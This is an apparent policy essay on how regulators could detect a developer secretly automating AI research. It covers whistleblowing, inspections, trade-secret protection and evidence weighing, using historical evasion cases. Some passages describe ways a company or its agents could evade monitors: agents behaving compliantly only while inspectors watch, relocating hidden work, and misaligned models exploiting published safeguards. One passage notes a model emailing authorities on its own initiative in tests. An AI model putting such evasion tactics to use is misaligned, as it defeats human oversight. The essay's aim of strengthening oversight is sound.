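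The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no rewards, as the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains. Paying whistleblowers a percentage of the fine, as the SEC does, would work badly for this offence. If a ban had the same maximum penalty as SB 53, 30 percent of it would be $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. If the fine were $2 billion, about what the EU could fine Anthropic for misleading information, even 10 percent would be $200 million, and an engineer who expected the fine to grow with the violation might wait before reporting it. A fixed reward for any confirmed violation, large enough to replace several years' pay and shares, would give the engineer a reason to report early.

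### Contracts, shares and visas

According to Sayidali and colleagues, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found in March that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reports because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable. The federal AI bill would help employees defend themselves after they had spoken. An SEC rule goes further by forbidding companies to impose such agreements, whether or not they silence anyone. The SEC imposed an $18 million penalty under this rule in its 2024 fiscal year.

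Shares give a company more influence over its staff than salaries do. At a private company, employees often can't sell vested shares unless the company arranges a sale. A stock market listing like Anthropic's reduces that influence, but employees can still lose shares that have not vested. They also lose money if their own report lowers the share price, and a 10 percent fall would cost an engineer with $5 million in shares $500,000. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether the federal bill would treat taking back an employee's shares as retaliation, and they suggest one sentence to make that explicit.

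Some engineers could face deportation if they lose their jobs for reporting a violation. Many foreign engineers in the United States hold H-1B visas, and they generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover threats to immigration status and to protect outside evaluators, who have access to a developer's models but no employment contract with it.

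Even a well-protected employee may struggle to prove why they lost their job. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of the executive objecting to a product launch. The company cited an unrelated accusation of misconduct, which the executive denies. Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. The company could still defend the dismissal but would have to prove its reason.

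### Partial views, mistakes and leaks

An engineer who maintains the scheduler sees which chips are busy but may not know what the jobs are for. A researcher on the same project might know the purpose but believe the company has declared it. Norvane can divide the work so that hardly anyone knows both how the chips are being used and why, which makes a rule based on the purpose of research especially hard to enforce through tips.

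Divided work also leads to honest mistakes. The engineer might not know that somebody approved the training run in another system, or that Norvane had described it in a confidential report. A regulator can often check this without contacting the company, by comparing the tip with the reports and compute records it already has. If the report lists the run and the chip-hours match, the inspector can close the case the same day.

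False reports are a smaller problem than companies tend to suggest, but a few people can create a lot of work. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 fiscal year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. A rival or an angry former employee could also falsely accuse Norvane to trigger an inspection. The EU directive deals with this by requiring penalties for people who knowingly report false information, while protecting people who make honest mistakes.

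Companies also legitimately fear that employees will leak secrets. An engineer who copied three weeks of agent logs would also be taking Norvane's training methods. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected breach of law. But the engineer seldom needs to copy anything. An inspector with access to the records needs only a job number, a date and a cluster name, which are nearly worthless to a competitor.

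### When only a few people know

Automation could make employee reports less likely by reducing the number of people who might see a violation. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, and each decides independently. If n people know, the chance of at least one report that year is 1 − 0.98^n.

| People who know | Chance of at least one report in a year |
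|---|---|
| 100 | 87 percent |
| 60 | 70 percent |
| 10 | 18 percent |
| 3 | 6 percent |

The 2 percent is invented, but the pattern holds for any small probability. Norvane could keep all 1,000 researchers on declared work and give the secret project to three people and several thousand agents, without shrinking its research staff. Each of those three would need a 49 percent chance of reporting to match the 87 percent chance that at least one of the original hundred would report.

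Each person would probably be less likely to report a violation in a small group, because the company can choose people it trusts, pay them more and easily work out who talked. The limits on internal access that Stix and colleagues recommend would protect the models from theft and misuse, but would also leave fewer people who could notice a violation.

The loss may be smaller than the table suggests. Three people who ran an entire project would each know most of it, so a single report could be far more complete than one from a member of a large team. The people who install the chips, pay for the electricity and investigate security alerts would also see traces of the project, and they may outnumber the researchers.

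An AI agent could in principle report its own developer. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed outside authorities when it found evidence of serious wrongdoing and its instructions encouraged bold action. Regulators could hardly depend on this, because the developer trains the agent and decides whether it can send email. An agent that misread an ordinary experiment could also leak secrets. The number of human witnesses therefore still matters, and a regulator could protect it by requiring several people from different departments to approve any large training run.

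### A channel suited to this offence

A law banning research automation should protect anyone who reports a company they reasonably believe has broken the ban, without requiring them to show danger or harm. Otherwise an engineer would have to wait until a model did serious harm before reporting. Protection should extend to contractors, data center staff and outside evaluators, since the best witness may be an electrician who has seen a building full of chips that the company never declared.

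Employees should report directly to the regulator that holds the compute records and the company's confidential reports. Several people may each know only part of a project, and one office can combine their accounts. A two-way anonymous inbox like the AI Office's suits this work well, because the first message will often leave out details that an inspector needs and can then ask for. The regulator should tell employees not to copy files, and should instead ask them where inspectors should look.

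Anonymity is much harder to preserve when only three people could have known about the violation. If an inspector went directly to the reported cluster the morning after a tip, Norvane would soon guess who had sent it. The inspector could instead wait a few days and include the cluster in a routine random check. Inspectors could also privately interview everyone with access to Norvane's clusters each quarter, including the electricians, so the company would learn nothing from seeing the engineer being interviewed.

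## Protecting trade secrets and security during inspection

A job number is nearly useless to a competitor, but the records it leads to can be very valuable. The transcript in which N-5 worked out why N-6 had stopped improving at mathematics contains the causes N-5 considered, the settings it tried and the fix that worked. An inspector needs this transcript to find out whether an agent designed the experiment, but a competitor could use it to fix the same fault in its own model and to learn how Norvane gets useful research out of its agents.

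Less sensitive records tend to be less informative. Norvane could hand over its total chip-hours without revealing its research methods, but no inspector could tell from the total who had designed the experiments. A leak could also defeat the purpose of a ban if a second company learned from an inspector's files how to automate its research.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

METR faced this conflict in its autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic. It had full control of its methods and conclusions, and it could tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something important. It could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence it found most informative.

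METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic withheld key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more compute). Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

Readers were left mainly with benchmark scores, which are consistent with a wide range of estimates. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish, but outsiders cannot check this. The missing analysis of bottlenecks is probably the greatest loss. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw nothing that would keep research from accelerating further. A government deciding whether to act this year or next would want to know how METR reached that conclusion.

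Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same argument in public and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The argument has merit beyond Anthropic's commercial interests, because if the withheld pages explained how to double the pace of AI progress, publishing them would help every other developer do it. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all. Brinsa points out that METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. METR also wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

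The reason applies to some of the withheld material more than the rest. A description of a new training method would help a rival. An estimate of algorithmic progress can be a single number, and a competitor who learned that Anthropic's methods had improved threefold in a year would still not know which methods. The competitor might learn from the number that a large improvement was possible, but that would help much less than a description of the method.

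Companies may also want secrecy to protect their reputations. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could attract criticism by disclosing that its models work with little human oversight. Only someone who has read the hidden text can tell whether a redaction protects a training method or the company's reputation. In this case that was METR, which depends on Anthropic for future access.

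Two other METR reviews show that the number of redactions is a poor measure of secrecy. Anthropic redacted nothing in the October review of a different part of its risk report, but Jurkovic and colleagues had based that review solely on the internal version of the report, so they had far less sensitive material to reveal. METR also had no specific redactions to comment on in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February report. That report nevertheless relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not made public, including its internal test suites and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. A law that regulates only redactions would not cover such a case, because a company that keeps the evidence in a separate document has nothing to redact.

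### Requests from Parliament and Congress

On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report on the company. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company refused to provide the full report. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. White also mentioned that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A regulator could hardly enforce such a limit without the kind of evidence that Anthropic withheld.

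Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but not for withholding it from a committee that would read it in private. The distinction is a good one, because Anthropic said it feared that other developers would learn from the material, and the committee does not train models. Anthropic still has some reason to be nervous, because in December 2018 another Commons committee published about 250 pages of internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed.

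The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees. A subpoena is much stronger than a letter. A company generally can't cite trade secrecy to refuse a congressional committee, although the committee may choose to respect the claim. The Constitution also protects members from lawsuits over what they reveal in official proceedings, so Anthropic would have to trust their discretion. Congress would learn only what METR knew in October, but enforcing a ban would require knowing what Anthropic did in every month after that.

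### What US law protects

American law protects trade secrets that companies give to the government. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from public requests. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, companies no longer have to show that release would seriously harm them. The exemption applies if they keep the information private, at least when the government has also assured them of privacy. A federal employee who leaks a trade secret can go to prison for up to a year.

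California's SB 53 exempts summaries of internal use from public records requests. It also lets developers redact the documents they must publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This resembles METR's arrangement with Anthropic, except that the developer writes the description itself. SB 53 does not assign an independent reader to compare the redacted and unredacted versions.

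A government that publishes a company's trade secrets may have to pay for them, because the Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property for public use without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court applied this rule to pesticide safety data that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency. Congress had later let the agency publish much of the data and use it in judging competitors' products. The Court held that trade secrets are property, and that Monsanto's rights depended on the law in force when it submitted each set of data. The law guaranteed confidentiality between 1972 and 1978, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim over data submitted after 1978, because it knew the agency might disclose the data and submitted it anyway in order to sell pesticides. Even for data from the protected years, Monsanto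 could seek compensation but could not block the agency from using or disclosing the data.

In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court sided with tobacco companies against Massachusetts. The state had required companies to list the ingredients of each brand and could publish the lists if doing so could reduce health risks. Massachusetts argued that the companies had accepted this condition by selling cigarettes there. The judge who wrote the lead opinion disagreed, because being allowed to sell a legal product is not a special benefit for which a state can demand a company's secrets. The judges in the majority did not all agree on the reasoning.

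A frontier developer would compare itself to Philip Morris, because it currently needs no licence to train a model. If Congress required one, developers would look more like Monsanto after 1978. But both disputes arose because a government wanted to publish secrets or use them to benefit competitors. A regulator that reads Norvane's transcripts and keeps them to itself has a much stronger legal position. The dates in *Monsanto* also matter, because California has promised to keep its quarterly summaries confidential. If it later published the old ones, developers could say they had relied on that promise. A new law should state from the start what inspectors may collect, whom they may share it with and what they may publish.

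The First Amendment also limits what a government can make a company say. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism, and the state would then publish the reports. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to express views on contested subjects. California later agreed not to enforce them. The AI company xAI has since challenged a state law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it is both a taking and compelled speech.

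Norvane would struggle to use *X Corp.* to avoid reporting how many chip-hours N-5 used, because that is a plain fact about its business. It would have a better argument against an order to publish an essay on whether its research remains under "meaningful human control". Requirements to report counts with fixed definitions are therefore easier to defend in court, and the reports are easier to check.

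### Spies, thieves and the regulator's archive

Inspections need separate rules for security-sensitive information and trade secrets, because leaks of each cause different harm. A trade secret loses value as competitors catch up, and a court can award money for its loss. Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's parameters, and the thief could use it to harm people who have no connection to the developer. Charnock and colleagues also warn that adversaries, and misaligned models themselves, could use published details of a company's safeguards to evade them. They mention that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Until a company fixes such vulnerabilities, a list of them is among the most dangerous documents an inspector can carry.

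A regulator that collected such lists, along with transcripts and training code, from every frontier developer would have an archive that no single company could match. Governments have often failed to protect similar collections. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and stole unpublished company announcements, which traders used to make more than $4 million. In January 2024 an intruder got into a federal system that held chemical plants' security assessments, though investigators found no evidence that the intruder took any data.

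The closest parallel comes from banking. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, disclosed that hackers had accessed staff emails containing sensitive information about the condition of banks. The intrusion had lasted more than a year. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon reportedly stopped sending the agency some information electronically. If an AI inspectorate were breached, a developer could likewise stop sending it some information, and would have a defensible reason for obstructing an inspection.

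Secrets are also at risk inside developers. In October 2026, TechSpot reported the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. The same month, eSecurity Planet reported that researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, had used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. By Cathedral's account, the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer details but no model weights or source code, and said Cathedral had overstated the risk.

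A secret can therefore leak before an inspector sees it, but each extra copy still adds risk. If Norvane and the regulator each had an independent 5 percent chance of a breach in a given year, the chance that at least one of them would lose the transcripts would be almost 10 percent. Inspectors also bring their own laptops and software, which could give intruders a way in, as software from an outside supplier did for Cathedral's agents.

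The regulator can avoid most of this by leaving the records where they are. It would keep only a fingerprint of each archive, to detect later changes, and require Norvane to store the originals for several years. Norvane could still destroy an archive and blame a failed disk, so the law would need to penalize lost records, whatever the cause. Leaving model parameters out of inspections would be even simpler, because an inspector rarely needs a copy of a model to find out who ran an experiment.

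### Showing less, or showing it to fewer people

An inspector can also protect secrets by limiting what anyone sees. Industry-wide totals reveal the least. For example, the government could publish that agents designed half of all experiments at the frontier without naming a company. Totals protect secrets poorly when few companies report. If only two did, each could subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. Totals also don't show whether a particular company, such as Norvane, has broken the law.

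Delayed publication suits facts that soon lose their commercial value. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers tell auditors and regulators immediately how an internal model is related to the public ones, and tell the public after a short delay. The delay doesn't affect regulators, but outsiders get the facts too late to influence a decision. A delay also hides more progress as research speeds up. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, a six-month delay now hides as much progress as a one-year delay used to.

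American patent courts have a well-tested method for handling documents that are too sensitive to copy. In a typical software case, the company puts its source code on a computer without an internet connection, in a locked room. The other side's experts may read it there, take notes and request a limited number of printed pages. Norvane could offer the regulator a similar reading room. But while a lawyer may need to understand a few thousand lines of code, Norvane's agents ran thousands of experiments in a quarter. No one could read all their logs, so inspectors would need software to search them. METR mostly used Anthropic's own models to analyse Anthropic's data, which keeps the data away from other companies. However, an inspector looking for a violation should not rely on a model supplied by the company under inspection. The regulator could instead bring its own model into the room on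 a computer that stays there permanently.

Cleared inspectors could see much more. The government would check their backgrounds, make them sign confidentiality agreements and prosecute leaks. But an inspector who spends the spring at Norvane and the summer at a competitor may still unintentionally draw on Norvane's ideas when advising the competitor. Patent courts commonly bar experts who have seen an opponent's code from helping to write patents in the same field for two years. A similar bar on advising competitors would help, but it would make inspectors even harder to recruit. Clearance would also exclude many foreign experts, and journalists and academics could not check the inspectors' conclusions any better than they can check METR's.

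### Managed access

Chemical weapons inspectors have dealt with a similar problem since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. Factories that make pesticides or medicines use some of the same chemicals and equipment as weapons plants, and their owners don't want foreigners to learn their processes. The convention therefore allows managed access, in which the inspected country may hide sensitive things unrelated to chemical weapons. A country that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way. The table shows how measures listed in the convention would apply to Norvane.

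| Measure in the convention | Equivalent at Norvane | What an inspector might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Removing sensitive papers from offices | Blanking out training methods in transcripts | A decision that makes sense only with the method |
| Covering equipment and logging off computers | Hiding N-6's settings in the job scheduler | Whether a run was a test or part of N-6's training |
| Testing samples only for relevant chemicals | Searching logs only for plans, launches and approvals | A violation that nobody thought to search for |
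| Letting inspectors pick some of the buildings | Letting inspectors pick 300 of 12,400 experiments | A single serious violation |
| Admitting only certain inspectors to some areas | Letting one inspector read N-6's training code | That inspector's mistakes |

The duty to offer an alternative is the most useful part. Suppose the inspector wants to know whether a person wrote the plan for an experiment, and Norvane refuses to show the plan. Norvane could instead show the plan's editing history with the text blanked out, so that the inspector sees who made each change, when, and how many words it affected. If N-5 wrote all 900 words and no person changed any, the inspector has the answer without learning what the experiment was about. If a researcher entered the whole plan in four minutes, the researcher probably copied it from somewhere, and the inspector has a reason to insist on seeing more.

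Managed access has a long but incomplete record. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has made thousands of routine visits to industrial sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out managed access in most detail for challenge inspections, which are surprise visits to suspected sites, but no country is known to have requested one. Governments have practised these inspections in exercises, but never against a country that was hiding a weapon. The organisation is also a target for spies. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers after catching them trying to hack the organisation's wireless network from a car parked next door.

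Managed access is also easier at a chemical factory than it would be at Norvane, because a nerve agent has the same chemical signature everywhere. Inspectors can set their instruments to compare a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and report only the matches, so they never see what else the factory makes. An experiment designed by an AI agent has no such signature, and an inspector may need to read the passage that Norvane wants to cover in order to decide a borderline case.

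### Getting an answer without seeing the records

A program can check a developer's records so that the inspector doesn't have to read them. The regulator writes a program that counts, for example, experiments above 2,000 chip-hours that started before anyone opened the plan. Norvane reads the program to make sure it copies nothing, then both sides watch it run on Norvane's records. The program outputs only the count. Cryptographic proofs of inference work on a similar principle, but a program like this can be used to check facts about people as well as models.

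Several companies can also compute a joint figure without trusting anyone with their data. Suppose Norvane and two competitors want to know how many experiments their agents designed between them. Norvane's figure is 7,440. It splits this into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, such as 5,000, −1,200 and 3,640, keeps one and sends one to each competitor. The others do the same. Each company then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the result, and the three results add up to the true total. No company has seen another's figure, though two of them could work out the third's by pooling what they know. Employers in Boston have used a similar method to measure the city's gender pay gap without showing anyone their payrolls.

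Neither method helps if the input is false. Norvane could enter a false figure, such as 4,000, and the arithmetic would still be correct. The regulator would first need fingerprints of the original records and an independent check that the records are complete, such as a comparison with the compute ledger. A series of answers can also leak secrets. An inspector who asks for the number of failed runs up to 9 March, and then up to 10 March, learns how many runs failed on a single day. Norvane could reasonably demand a limit on the number of questions, but investigations depend on follow-up questions. If the first count showed 60 unapproved experiments, the inspector would want to open some of them, which would require a person to read the records.

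### When inspection is worse than no agreement

Two countries might both want to ban research automation and still fail to agree on inspections. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An arms race is expensive, so rivals should often prefer a deal, but each needs to monitor the other to verify compliance. Monitoring also reveals information that helps a rival attack or get ahead. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring is intrusive enough to catch cheating but limited enough to leave both sides secure. Otherwise they keep arming, even though both would be better off with an agreement they could trust.

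Coe and Vaynman found this problem in great-power rivalry before the Second World War, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had to let United Nations inspectors look for banned weapons, and its leaders feared the inspections would help the United States attack them. The fear had some basis. Shortly after American and British air strikes in December 1998, newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's security services.

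The argument applies only weakly to an American regulator inspecting an American company. The government does not compete with Norvane and would be worse off if foreign rivals got Norvane's methods. It can also compel access, punish leaks and pay compensation, which no authority can do reliably between two great powers. Norvane has competitors, but a regulator can keep the company's secrets from them. The problem is worse for voluntary schemes, because a company that fears a leak can decline to take part.

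The argument is much stronger between the United States and China. A Chinese inspector in Norvane's reading room could learn both how to improve Chinese models and where Norvane's security was weak. A country can move a missile after an inspector learns its location, but Norvane can't take back a training method once a rival understands it. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Coding agents fit that description well.

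How much inspectors would have to see depends on what the two governments agreed to limit. They could enforce a cap on chips by counting machines and measuring electricity, which would reveal the location and size of data centers but no research methods. They would have to read transcripts to enforce a rule on human control, and neither government is likely to let the other do that. The two countries might therefore agree to limit compute and have their own regulators check who makes the research decisions, although each would then have to trust the other's regulator. The country with the better models would have more to reveal, even if both sides exchanged inspectors on equal terms.

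## Weighing the signals together and reaching a finding

Inspectors who see only part of a company's records will usually find several weak signs of a violation and no proof. Suppose three such signs turn up at Norvane in April 2027. The compute ledger has an unusually large unexplained remainder, some approvals were implausibly fast, and an engineer reports that agents are training a model nobody approved. Each sign could have an innocent explanation, and the regulator has to judge how much they prove together.

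### Multiplying the odds

The usual method starts with the odds of a violation before any signs appeared. The inspector then multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio for each sign. This ratio is how many times as often the sign appears at a company breaking the rule as at one obeying it.

Suppose the inspector initially thinks that one in ten companies like Norvane is breaking the rule, which makes the odds 1 to 9. The compute discrepancy is 3 times likelier if there is a violation, the fast approvals are 4 times likelier and the engineer's report is 5 times likelier. Then:

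odds of a violation = 1/9 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 60/9, or about 6.7 to 1

Of every 69 companies with all three signs, 60 would be breaking the rule, so the probability of a violation is about 87 percent. The engineer's report is the strongest of the three signs, but by itself it would have raised the probability to only 36 percent.

The ratios are estimates, and small errors in them compound. If all three true ratios were a third lower, the 87 percent would fall to 66. An inspector can improve the estimates by checking how often honest companies have discrepancies of the same size. It is harder to learn how often guilty companies have them, because nobody has caught one yet.

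### Two signs from the same logs

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent, meaning that nothing other than a violation makes them likely to appear together. But the compute discrepancy and the approval times both come from Norvane's logs. Suppose Norvane moved those logs to a new server in February. The move could have lost some job records, leaving chip-hours unexplained, and stamped hundreds of old approvals with the same minute.

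| Sign | At a company breaking the rule | At a company obeying it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute discrepancy | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Fast approvals | 60% | 15% | 4 |
| Both, if independent | 36% | 3% | 12 |
| Both, if one log fault can cause both | 36% | 9% | 4 |

With the log fault, the two signs together provide no more evidence than the fast approvals alone. The odds become 1/9 × 4 × 5, or 20 to 9, and the probability of a violation falls from 87 to 69 percent, which more than doubles the chance that Norvane is innocent.

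If the engineer noticed the problem by reading the same logs, their report adds almost nothing, and the probability drops to about 31 percent. An inspector should therefore ask the engineer early on how they know. Someone whose manager told them to relabel a job has independent evidence, and so does an electricity company whose meter shows the missing chip-hours.

A Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes to the signs they produce, can keep track of these connections. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) describes one for an inspector who must decide whether an object is the nuclear weapon its owner declared. It includes the measuring device's error rates, the chance that someone tampered with the device, and the inspector's judgment that the owner would try a substitute only if it was very likely to pass. A similar network for Norvane would link the server move to both signs it could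 cause. In that network, a clean result from any test Norvane had time to prepare for would count for little.

The calculation should include reassuring evidence too. In the earlier audit example, a sample of 300 records had a 78 percent chance of revealing a violation if the company was guilty. Finding nothing would be 22 percent as likely at a guilty company as at an innocent one, so it would lower the probability of guilt from 69 percent to 33 percent.

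An inspector who searches widely also has to allow for coincidence. If each of 20 honest clusters has a 5 percent chance of a large discrepancy, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will have it. Treating that discrepancy as if the inspector had checked only one cluster would be a mistake.

### Biopreparat and the cost of low expectations

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then built a huge secret programme to develop them. The treaty had no inspections. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) reports that much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation with 52 sites and probably at least 50,000 staff. Biopreparat appeared to do civilian biotechnology, but civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any site.

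In 1979, anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological facility. This was a strong sign of a biological weapons program, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. That year a senior British official described the threat of biological weapons as nebulous. Western governments had closed intelligence desks and thought mainly about nuclear weapons, so they gave little weight to what they saw. A low starting estimate can have the same effect when an assessor calculates odds. Someone who starts at one in a thousand would reach only 6 percent after all three signs at Norvane.

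Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, exposed it after defecting to Britain in October 1989. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, uses internal Soviet documents to trace what followed. Britain and the United States protested privately in May 1990, and the Soviet foreign minister prepared to answer in August, "We have no biological weapons." Western experts first visited in January 1991, 15 months after the defection, and left more suspicious. A second senior defector followed in 1992, and Russia's president admitted the programme that year.

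The Soviet biological weapons programme is a good comparison for how prohibited AI research could be disguised, because its legal and illegal work used the same skills and equipment. It is a weaker guide to how such research might be exposed. The programme had 50,000 staff, and therefore many potential defectors, whereas three people and several thousand agents could run a prohibited project at Norvane. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that even Biopreparat's managers had no clearance to learn of top-level decisions. A well-placed witness at an AI company might likewise know what the agents did but not who ordered it.

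### Iraq's undeclared factories

Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked Iraq's declared nuclear material twice a year at a site called Tuwaitha. Thome (1992), a former member of the agency's Iraq team, recalls that the agency knew only what it had learned from these inspections. Meanwhile, Iraq was developing ways to enrich uranium for a bomb at the same site, in buildings the inspectors had no routine reason to enter.

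Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, according to Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors who later uncovered it, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*. A European foundry cast huge iron cores for Iraq's separators, in a rough form chosen to avoid suspicion, and Western suppliers sold Iraq specialised steel and machine tools. The programme left these signs in several countries, but nobody put them together. Experts were also watching for the methods they would have chosen themselves, and had dismissed Iraq's main method, which used magnets to separate uranium, as an unpromising relic of the 1940s.

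The Gulf War exposed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme almost by accident. After a few rockets hit a building at Tarmiya in 1991, hundreds of people rushed to remove equipment, and the Americans realised the site was important. In May, an engineer fled Iraq and described the project. On 28 June, inspectors arrived at a military compound without notice and photographed about 100 trucks leaving by the back. In September, they found the programme's records in Baghdad and kept them through a four-day siege in a car park. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, it would probably have had a small nuclear arsenal by the mid-1990s, according to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

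*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that this kind of inspection repeatedly missed undeclared sites because it focused on declared ones. Governments strengthened inspections after the failure in Iraq, and the strongest system that followed has had no known major failure. An AI regulator that checked only the models and clusters on Norvane's list would repeat the earlier mistake. Norvane's hidden group would also be harder to detect by its power supply than Iraq's Tarmiya site. Tarmiya had a 175-megawatt substation, enough for more than 100,000 AI chips, while the hidden group of 100 researchers needs about 4,400.

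Iraq also shows that an insider's accusation can be false. In the years before the American-led invasion of 2003, an exiled Iraqi scientist wrongly told Western intelligence agencies that the weapons programmes were still active. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, writes that by then the IAEA had thoroughly documented that Iraq had no nuclear programme of any kind. An insider's report had been correct in 1991, but this one was not, so the regulator needs to check what such a witness could have seen.

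### Volkswagen's test software

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and relaxed them on the road.

Regulators had reason to be suspicious. American truck engine makers had settled a case over similar software in 1998, and in 2011 the European Commission's research centre reported that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. But official approval still depended on the laboratory test. In 2013, West Virginia University researchers drove three diesel cars with measuring equipment on board, and published the results in May 2014. Two Volkswagens emitted up to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The BMW's result made the evidence much stronger because it weakened the innocent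 explanation that any diesel pollutes more on the road.

Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars, found that the problem remained, and joined the federal government in withholding approval for new models. In August 2015, an employee explained the software to Californian officials against instructions from superiors. Volkswagen confessed in September, 16 months after the researchers published their results.

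This is the closest of the three cases to a ban on research automation, because Volkswagen used software to obey a rule only while someone was checking. Norvane could similarly make its agents wait for human approval whenever an inspector was logged in. Since outsiders can't rent N-5 and test it the way anyone could rent a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust, an inspector would have to rely on unannounced checks of random chip-hours, preferably with meters that Norvane doesn't control.

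### Where prohibited work could go

A developer under inspection might move prohibited work out of the places inspectors visit. The table describes the main possibilities in general terms.

| New location | What would look normal at Norvane | What would still leave a trace |
|---|---|---|
| An affiliated company | Staff numbers and chip-hours | Payments, staff transfers, the affiliate's chip purchases |
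| A contractor | The job scheduler | Invoices and the contractor's access to N-5 |
| A foreign site | Domestic chips and electricity use | Chip sales, foreign power use, intelligence reports |
| A relabelled project | The ledger's total | Agent logs, missing customers, employees |

Large hidden sites are the easiest to rule out. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) calculates that the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be identified. Further tracing would probably leave about a million unaccounted for, which would put a rough upper limit on the size of the largest secret cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centers need many other specialised components, so suppliers' records could also help to reveal a hidden one.

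A small site could easily escape these checks. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. At that rate, the hidden group's 4,400 chips would need less than 6 megawatts. The same paper reports that roughly 500 data centers worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, so a site this small would not stand out on any power grid.

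Many ideas take even less compute to develop. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop around half of the new methods behind two leading models. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers clusters that small effectively undetectable.

However, Norvane would eventually want to use what the hidden group had learned. Many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, so Norvane would have to try them on a big cluster, and inspectors are most likely to watch the biggest clusters. Scher therefore proposes checking the code used in large training runs for new methods. If N-6's training program contained an unfamiliar technique that none of Norvane's 12,400 recorded experiments had tested, the inspector could ask where it came from. Norvane might have an honest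 answer, such as a published paper or a new employee. This check would fail if the hidden site were large enough to train the finished model as well.

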